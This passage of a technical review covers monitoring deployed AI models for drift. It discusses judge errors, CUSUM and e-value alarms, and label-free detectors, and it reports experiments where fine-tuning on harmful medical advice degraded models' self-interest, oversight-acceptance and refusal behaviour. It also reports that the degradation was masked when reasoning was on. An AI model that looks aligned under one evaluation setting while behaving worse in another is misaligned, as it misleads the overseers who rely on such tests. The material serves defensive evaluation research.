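For the null test, every version of a model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two samples is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

To give the models known amounts of harmful training data, Kaplan trained them further on answers to 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each model with a version trained only on correct advice, because further training can change a model even if the data are harmless. Training on correct medical advice alone reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

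The smallest drift that the test would detect with 80% power, in percentage points, depended on the model and the questions:

| | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Refusing harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5 to 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.7 | 11 to 15 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 to 8.0 | 8.6 to 8.7 | 22 to 23 |
| Llama | 8.3 to 10.8 | 7.6 to 11.3 | 20 to 21 |

With reasoning turned on, Qwen gave the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions. A rate that high varies little by chance, so even a small drop is noticeable.

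When the test finds no drift, an equivalence bound shows how large a drift it could have missed. The bound is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. Training on 75% harmful advice changed Qwen's self-interest score by −1.2 points with reasoning on (interval −2.9 to +0.9), so the bound is ±2.9 points. Training on correct advice changed Llama's score by −2.2 points (interval −8.6 to +4.2), so the bound is ±8.6 points. Neither change was significant. Qwen's bound is somewhat too narrow because the two versions ran on different servers, which could shift scores by up to about 3 points.

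Kaplan also measured where the noise came from. The judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored 600 replies, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variance in the self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. A perfectly consistent judge would therefore narrow the confidence intervals by at most 8%, while doubling the number of questions would narrow them by about 29%.

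### Drift that an overall score or reasoning can hide

In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score fell by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance, while the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. On the new questions, the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

Qwen's results also depended on whether it reasoned before answering. The table shows the change in the self-interest score, in points, compared with training on correct advice:

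| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | | | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The 75% version of Qwen would pass a test with reasoning on, but the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off. On new medical questions, that version gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off. Its internal activations had also moved 71% of the way to those of the version trained only on harmful advice. So the ±2.9-point bound applies only to Qwen with reasoning on. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and Kaplan recommends testing both settings.

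It is unclear why reasoning hides the drift. The harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed Qwen's direct answers more than its answers after reasoning. Reasoning might also bring back the effects of the model's original safety training. In one experiment with the 75% version, the drift was 23 points without reasoning, 15 points when Kaplan replaced the reasoning with a row of dots, and 5 points after brief real reasoning. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter, although he chose this comparison after seeing the data. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large in bigger models.

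### Judge errors in before-and-after comparisons

Kaplan argues that a judge can be less capable than the model it scores, because constant errors cancel when the same judge scores the model before and after a change. Subtracting one judged rate from the other shows how far this is true:

p(after) − p(before) = J × [θ(after) − θ(before)]

Subtracting one measured pass rate from another cancels the judge's constant tendency to pass wrong answers, but the result is still the true change multiplied by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If J is positive but below 1, the measured change has the right direction but is too small. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, J is 0.8, so a fall from 90% to 80% is measured as a fall from 82% to 74%.

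Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of a corrected estimate grows with 1/J², which is 1.56 for this judge. An operator therefore needs at least 56% more answers to detect the same change, and many more if the rate is close to 0% or 100%, where false alarms add a lot of noise. The two-period formula gives these numbers of answers in each period:

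| True change | Perfect grading | Judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 389 | 610 |
| 90% to 80% | 197 | 417 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,316 | 24,391 |

Scoring the same replies twice doesn't reveal this problem, because a judge that makes the same mistake both times looks consistent. Kaplan's finding about questions and judges therefore applies only to random judge error. In his check of 60 replies, the judge agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, though an AI assistant did most of the reviewing. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.96, replacing it with a perfect judge would reduce the number of questions needed by about 15%, so his advice to add questions would still hold for self-interest.

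The evidence is less convincing for medical advice because the judge recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful, though it passed all the correct ones. With reasoning off, the Qwen version trained only on harmful advice gave harmful answers to 54% of new medical questions, according to the judge. If the judge missed the same share of Qwen's harmful answers, the corrected figure is about 70% (0.54/0.77).

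A more serious problem is that the judge's error rates may differ between an old and a new version of the model. The null test, which Kaplan cites as evidence that the errors cancel, can't rule this out because it compares a model with itself, so the error rates are the same by design. Suppose an update makes wrong answers more persuasive and lowers the judge's specificity from 0.9 to 0.7. If true accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, the judged rate rises from 74% to 75%.

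Fiedler found a much larger reversal between two different models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's scores placed it 12.7 points behind and another's placed it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased the error, leaving Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. On mathematics questions, the judges' J values for the two models did not differ significantly, yet both judges' scores still showed a gap of about four points when the models were almost equally accurate.

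Two versions of one model are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the judge's errors on them should be more alike too. An operator still has to check this by having people grade some answers from each version. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that high average accuracy is not enough. For example, a judge could be right about 95% of the answers from both versions, but wrongly pass 5% of the old version's and wrongly reject 5% of the new one's. The measured pass rate would then fall by ten points even if the true rate had not changed.

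### When the judge itself changes

Operators also replace their judges. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Each replacement caused a different problem:

| Replacement | Main change in the scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | About a third of a standard deviation more lenient | Adjust the scale |
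| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | Score the old cases again |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Do not use the new judge |

The new Mistral judge itself had a failure that showed only across many outputs. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a person reading a few of its reviews might have noticed nothing wrong. It could also still tell good code from bad, so a test on code might have missed the problem. Operators therefore have to test a new judge on their own kind of material.

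Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before switching to a new judge. It checks whether the scores have bunched together, whether the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same judge, and whether the average has moved. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the audit then gave sensible results on two further replacements. It is better at identifying the kind of change than its size. For the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit found a shift of 0.45 standard deviations towards strictness, but the shift was 0.73 on a larger set of proposals.

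A provider may also update a judge without notice. If the new version is stricter, scores fall and the product seems to have gotten worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the product by using anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. The current judge rescores the anchors at regular intervals. Because the answers never change, any shift in their scores must come from the judge.

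Li tested this by replacing the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, which shifted average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one anchor check for every five new answers, the system detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 answers. With 50 anchors and one check per 20 answers, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li told the original judge to grade more strictly, the system correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all runs on the second. To do so, it sometimes had to wait for up to 300 more answers before attributing a change to the product.

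An operator who has kept the old answers can have the new judge score the answers from both periods. Kaplan recommends saving every reply for this reason, and later applied a second judge with a seven-point scale to his own replies. Rescoring doesn't help if the new judge gives nearly everything the same score. *PromptOps* (2026) warns that even an unchanged judge can become less accurate when users make different kinds of requests. Anchors from last year's traffic may therefore no longer be representative.

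### Combining human and machine scores

A small human-graded sample can correct a large machine-graded one without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's average and subtract its average error:

estimate = (judge's average on N answers) − (average of judge's score minus human score on n other answers)

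Suppose a judge passes 74% of 10,000 answers. People grade another 300 answers from the same traffic and pass 81%, while the judge passes 75% of those 300. The judge's pass rate on the 300 is 6 points too low, so the estimated pass rate after correction is 74 + 6 = 80%.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge − human)/n + Var(judge)/N

When the judge is good, its errors vary less than the human grades do, so the estimate is more precise. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and a true rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 3.6 points, compared with 4.5 points from the 300 human grades alone. This raises the effective sample size from 300 to about 470.

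A poor judge can make this estimate less precise than the human grades alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve that problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on N answers − judge's average on the n human-graded ones)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The data determine the best value, which is about 0.65 in the example. The estimate becomes 81 + 0.65 × (74 − 75), or about 80.4%, and the effective sample size rises to about 620. A judge that is right only 68% of the time would increase the effective sample size much less. If it made both kinds of error equally often and half the answers were right, 300 human grades would give an effective sample size of at most about 350.

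Detecting drift requires fresh human grades in each period, because a correction based on old grades can be wrong later. Suppose people graded answers in March, when 90% were right and the judge passed 82%, giving a correction of +8 points. In June, 80% are right and the judge passes 74%. Reusing March's correction gives 82%, so accuracy seems to have fallen by 8 points instead of 10. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer a correction based on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which gives the right answer here. But that correction assumes the two rates stay the same, and Fiedler's biology example shows how badly it can fail when they differ.

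The operator also doesn't need many human grades. By the two-period formula, detecting the fall from 90% to 80% takes about 102 human grades in each period if the judge scores a very large number of other answers, compared with 197 without a judge. However, *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the usual confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so an operator can't simply recalculate it every morning.

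## Alarms that can be checked every day

People who run a live system want to check its figures every day, but most of the tests described so far are valid for only one look. Suppose a team runs a new calibration test each day, at the 5% level, on a well-calibrated system that never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

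Retesting a growing record also produces false alarms, though more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 forecasts from each of two equally good forecasters. An ordinary test at the 5% level gave a false positive 12% of the time when the analyst tested after 150, 300, 450 and 600 forecasts and stopped at the first significant result. If the analyst keeps testing indefinitely, a false positive is certain.

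A Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which must be known in advance. For thirty daily tests, each would have to meet a level of 0.17%. But monitoring usually has no planned end, so the operator doesn't know how many tests there will be.

### CUSUM charts

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It adds up small deviations until they become too large to ignore. For an assistant that marks its answers "90% sure", a simple version is

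Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ)

where wₜ is +6 if answer t is wrong and −1 if it is right. The score stays level on average when one answer in seven (14%) is wrong. That lies between the 10% error rate that the assistant claims and the 20% that the operator wants to detect, so the score tends to fall in the first case and rise in the second. The operator raises an alarm when the score reaches a fixed line, such as 30.

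Here are ten answers, of which seven are right:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| CUSUM score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 15 | 14 |

The first three right answers leave the score at zero because a CUSUM score can't fall below zero, so they don't offset later errors. The score peaks at 16, well below the alarm line.

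A false alarm will eventually happen, so engineers set the line by the average time until the first one. If answers are independent and 90% are right, a line at 30 gives a false alarm after about 920 answers on average. The detection delay, which is the average number of answers before the alarm when the score starts at zero, is 61 if accuracy is 80% and about 144 if it is 85%.

Raising the line to 50 increases the average time to a false alarm to about 9,500 answers and the delay at 80% accuracy to about 110. A team that grades 50 answers a day would then have a false alarm roughly every six months instead of every 18 days, with one extra day of delay. This is because the time to a false alarm grows exponentially with the height of the line, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

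### E-values

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the payout on a one-dollar bet against the hypothesis, at odds that give no advantage if the hypothesis is true. To test a stated probability of 90% against an alternative of 80%, each answer contributes

e = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89 if it is right  
e = 0.2/0.1 = 2 if it is wrong

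If the assistant really is right 90% of the time, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1. The operator multiplies these factors together, as if reinvesting all the winnings in the next bet. The ten answers above give:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running product | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 4.44 | 3.95 | 3.51 |

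Statisticians call this running product a test martingale. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. To keep the chance of ever having a false alarm to at most 5%, the operator sets the alarm at 20 and can check the product after every answer, for as long as the monitoring lasts. The product of 3.51 is weak evidence against the hypothesis. If the next three answers were also wrong, the product would reach 28 and the CUSUM score 32, so both alarms would go off.

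The two methods are closely related, since six CUSUM points correspond to a doubling of the product and one point to a factor of about 0.89. The main difference is that the CUSUM score can't fall below zero, while the product can shrink without limit. If accuracy is 80% from the start, the product takes about 74 answers on average to reach 20. But after 500 answers from a calibrated assistant, the product is typically about 10⁻⁸, and if accuracy then falls to 80%, the alarm takes about 490 more answers. Starting a new product each month avoids this long delay, but twelve monthly tests at the 5% level can have up to a 46% chance of a false alarm in a year.

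A CUSUM therefore suits an operator who expects a good system to go wrong at some unknown time. An e-value is better for a claim that someone may dispute, because the 5% limit covers the whole test. An example is the claim that a new system has been overconfident since its release.

E-values also depend on the chosen alternative. With an alternative of 80%, the product tends to grow only if true accuracy is below about 85.5%, so the test would probably never detect a fall from 90% to 87%. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, so an operator can run tests against 87%, 80% and 70% and average the products. An operator can also average across subgroups, such as seven tasks. A fault in one task then triggers the alarm once that task's product reaches 140, which takes about 117 answers from that task instead of 74.

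### Evidence from weather and baseball forecasts

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, used e-values to check forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and precipitation at 22 German weather stations. The forecasts came from the European centre's 50-member ensemble after statistical correction, and the record had almost 1,900 days per station. They used the first year to estimate the shape of the PIT histogram. After that, each day's e-value was the height of the estimated curve at that day's PIT value. If outcomes had often fallen near the top of the forecast range and that day's outcome did too, the e-value was above 1.

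At Schwerin, the product for one-day wind forecasts was above ten million at the end of 2011 but ended near zero. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias reversed, so the two errors nearly cancelled out and the PIT histogram for the whole period looked almost flat. The product shrank after the reversal because its bets were still on the old bias. A falling product therefore doesn't prove that forecasts have become calibrated.

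On the island of Helgoland, the temperature forecasts were too low from January to June and fairly well calibrated for the rest of the year, so evidence against them built up only in the first half of each year. The correction method already treated April to September separately from October to March, but that split didn't match the errors. A plot of the product over time showed when the errors occurred, and nobody had to choose the seasons in advance.

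Valentin ran a similar test on a simple temperature model, using its 365 daily forecasts for 2016. The product for its 90% intervals passed 20 between about day 100 and day 150, then fell back. A one-sided test on the full year found no overconfidence. The early alarm was still valid, but it was evidence about those days, not about the model's condition in December.

Henzi and Ziegel used e-values to compare forecasters instead of testing their calibration. They took ten years of rain forecasts for the airports at Brussels, Frankfurt, London Heathrow and Zurich, and kept half of each record for testing. For five-day forecasts at Brussels, a method designed for rain had a Brier score of 0.161, against 0.171 for a general-purpose method. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.0002, but the e-value was 17, just short of the 20 needed for significance at the 5% level. The e-value test has less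 power because it allows the results to be checked at any time.

An e-value can also be large when two methods perform almost equally well overall. In another comparison at Brussels, for three-day forecasts, the e-value was above 100 although the Brier scores were 0.134 and 0.136 and the ordinary p-value was 0.19. The hypothesis tested was that the second method was at least as good on every occasion, so rejecting it shows only that the first method was better some of the time.

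Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, consider that hypothesis too strict for most purposes and test which forecaster is better on average. They calculate a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has a 95% chance of containing the true average difference at every point in time. They apply it to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds had better Brier scores on average, but establishing this took about 10,000 games, roughly four seasons.

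### An alarm for an overconfident robot

In a second example, Valentin simulated a robot that estimates its position from noisy measurements of its distance to fixed beacons. The robot's software represents its uncertainty as a cloud of 500 possible positions. Something pushes the robot steadily in one direction, but the software doesn't account for this, so the cloud may be in the wrong place or too narrow. (Drift here means this physical push.)

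At each step, the monitor picks a random direction and measures every position in the cloud along it. It then checks whether the robot's true position falls within the middle 90% of the cloud. Each hit or miss gives an e-value, as in the example of the ten answers, and the alarm goes off when the product of these values passes 20. Valentin ran the 500-step simulation 20 times at each of three drift strengths.

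| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | none |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

The alarm went off earlier and more often as the drift increased, as it should. But even with the strongest drift, 11 of the 20 runs ended without an alarm, so the absence of an alarm is not proof of calibration. The median of 143 steps covers only the nine runs with an alarm, which makes detection look faster than it was.

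Two features of the test may explain many of the misses. Random directions dilute a fault that lies mainly along one direction, much as pooling tasks dilutes a fault in one of them. The drift may also have had little effect on calibration as the monitor measured it, and a calibration monitor can't be expected to detect every physical fault that leaves calibration nearly intact. In a related comparison, intervals that should have contained the true position 50% of the time did so 49% of the time.

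The limit on false alarms comes from Ville's inequality, not from these 20 runs. Valentin treats the absence of alarms under mild drift as a sign that false alarms are under control, but mild drift is still a fault, and the paper reports no runs without drift. The inequality does not limit missed faults, so an operator has to estimate those by introducing faults of known size, as Kaplan did with harmful training data.

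### Late and missing outcomes

A monitor can't detect an error until someone has graded the answer. If a team grades 50 answers a day but each grade arrives a week after the answer, a CUSUM with an alarm threshold of 30 takes about eight days to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, and seven of those days are spent waiting for grades.

Late outcomes also complicate the calculation. Three-day forecasts issued every day overlap, so their errors can be correlated and their e-values can't just be multiplied together. Arnold and colleagues instead multiply the e-values of every third forecast, which gives three products, and average the products. This greatly reduces statistical power. If a single product over all the days would have reached 1,000, each of the three reaches only about 10, and so does their average. Raising an alarm the first time the average crosses the threshold requires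 a further correction, which for three-day forecasts reduces the evidence to about a third.

Answers from the same chatbot conversation cause a similar problem. If one misunderstanding makes five answers in a row wrong, the product is multiplied by 32 and the CUSUM score rises by 30, so a single conversation can set off either alarm. The operator can avoid this by grading only one randomly chosen answer per conversation.

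An e-value remains valid when outcomes are missing if the reason they are missing is unrelated to whether the answer was right. The operator gives each missing outcome an e-value of 1, which leaves the product unchanged. User reports usually don't meet this condition. Suppose users report 30% of wrong answers and confirm 10% of right ones. Even if 90% of all answers are right, a quarter of those with feedback will be wrong, and the product will typically pass 20 after about 40 pieces of feedback. To prevent this, the operator should choose answers to grade at random, before anyone knows how they turned out, and then grade every answer chosen.

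Grading speed can introduce the same bias if wrong answers can be graded sooner than right ones, as with forecasting questions that resolve early. The remedy is again to enter every answer in the chart after the same fixed wait.

### Detecting deterioration without outcomes

In some settings, outcomes arrive too late to be useful or not at all. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a monitor called D3M for classifiers, which are models that assign each case to a category. It relies on the idea that different models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on unfamiliar ones. D3M works in three stages:

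1. The developer trains the classifier with a final layer that holds a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Drawing from this range produces many slightly different versions of the classifier.
2. Using held-out cases from the same source as the training data, the developer draws many batches. For each batch, D3M finds how often each version disagrees with the main classifier and records the highest rate.
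3. After deployment, D3M does the same for each batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate exceeds, for example, 95% of the rates recorded in the second stage.

Suppose that in 95% of the earlier batches of 50 patients, no version disagreed with the main classifier on more than eight patients. If one version disagrees on 11 patients in a new batch, D3M raises an alarm without needing data on how those patients fared.

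The clinical evidence comes from GEMINI, a collection of hospital records from general internal medicine. The classifier predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. In the first test, Nguyen and colleagues trained it on records from before 2018 and applied it to records from later half-years. The classifier's performance hardly changed, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. Methods that look for any change in the patient data raised many alarms, according to the project's web page.

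For the second test, the researchers trained the classifier on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85. As the share of older patients grew, the classifier's performance fell and D3M raised alarms more often. This shows that D3M can detect a large, artificial change. The hospital data contained no natural deterioration over time, so it can't show whether D3M would have detected one.

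On three public datasets, with batches of 50 cases and a false alarm rate of 10%, D3M detected deterioration 69% of the time in heart disease records, 74% in everyday photographs and 99% in microscope images of lymph nodes. An older method, Detectron, detected it 82%, 83% and 96% of the time, but it needs the training data and further training during monitoring. D3M's detection rate on the heart records also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so one hospital's copy might work well while another's missed most of the deterioration.

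D3M's guarantees depend on strong assumptions, most importantly that the right answer for a given case stays the same. If a new treatment halves the death rate for a certain kind of patient, the old predictions become wrong, but the patients' records look the same and the versions agree as much as before, so D3M would miss the change. It would also miss the effect of a new law that made a chatbot's standard answer to a legal question wrong.

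The theory also assumes independent cases and a limited change in the kinds of cases. If κ is the largest allowed difference between the old and new mix of cases and ε is the error rate allowed on familiar cases, an increase in disagreement proves that performance has fallen only when it is at least

2(κ + ε)

With κ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the proof covers only rises in disagreement of at least 50 percentage points, though smaller rises can still be useful warnings. Nguyen and colleagues also show that D3M can fail, however many cases it has, when performance falls but the highest disagreement rate is no higher on new cases than on familiar ones. This is more likely if the original classifier is poor.

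The false alarm rate applies to each batch, so thirty daily checks at the 5% level again carry a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. A hospital could instead put the disagreement rates on a CUSUM chart. D3M also doesn't yet work for a language model that classifies text by following a prompt, because D3M needs the special final layer.

### Sequential monitoring of language models

Hospitals that use one language model for many tasks may have too few known errors in each task to trigger an alarm. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests grouping tasks that rely on the same ability. In its hypothetical example, a model sometimes leaves out information when it summarises hospital stays, drafts notes from consultations and writes discharge instructions. The omissions are too rare to notice in any one task, but together they show that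 the model fails when the input is too long.

Grouping tasks can shorten the detection delay. If each of the three tasks has 20 graded answers a week and accuracy falls from 90% to 80% in all of them, the CUSUM with its line at 30 takes about three weeks to detect the drop in a single task and one week with all three combined. If only one task gets worse, the other two make the drop in combined accuracy smaller. Kellogg and colleagues leave it to future work to decide how often hospitals should check and where to set the alarm thresholds.

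Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, published a more general framework in June 2026. It treats a deployed model as a sequence of dependent interactions, each made up of a prompt, a response and any feedback from users or tools. The operator reduces each interaction to a score Zₜ, such as whether the model refused a request or how far its confidence was from the outcome. The alarm time is

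τ = the first t at which Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

Here W is a statistic that accumulates evidence of change, such as a CUSUM score, and b is the alarm threshold. The operator sets b using data from a reference period so that false alarms are acceptably rare. After an alarm, the operator might recalibrate the system, send cases to human reviewers or switch off the affected feature. Xie adds that a change in the system's behaviour can also invalidate earlier calibration guarantees, which the operator may then have to suspend and rebuild.

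The framework's main advantage over a standard CUSUM is that it allows each score to depend on earlier ones. Users change their questions in response to earlier answers, and a model's response depends on the conversation so far. Xie therefore proposes looking for a change in how each score depends on the past, instead of assuming that scores are independent before and after a change. If the operator has a good model of this dependence, one long, unlucky conversation would not look like a fault in the whole system.

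Nobody has yet shown that the framework works on real traffic. Xie's paper is a discussion piece with no experiments. It doesn't recommend a particular score, statistic or alarm line, or give false alarm rates or detection delays for a language model. Estimating these rates and delays would take long records in which the times of real changes are known, and providers seldom publish those. It is also unclear how long a reference period stays valid when users, retrieved documents and tools keep changing. If the operator updates the reference too often, a slow decline will become part of it and never trigger the alarm, but if the operator never updates it, harmless changes in what users ask for eventually will.
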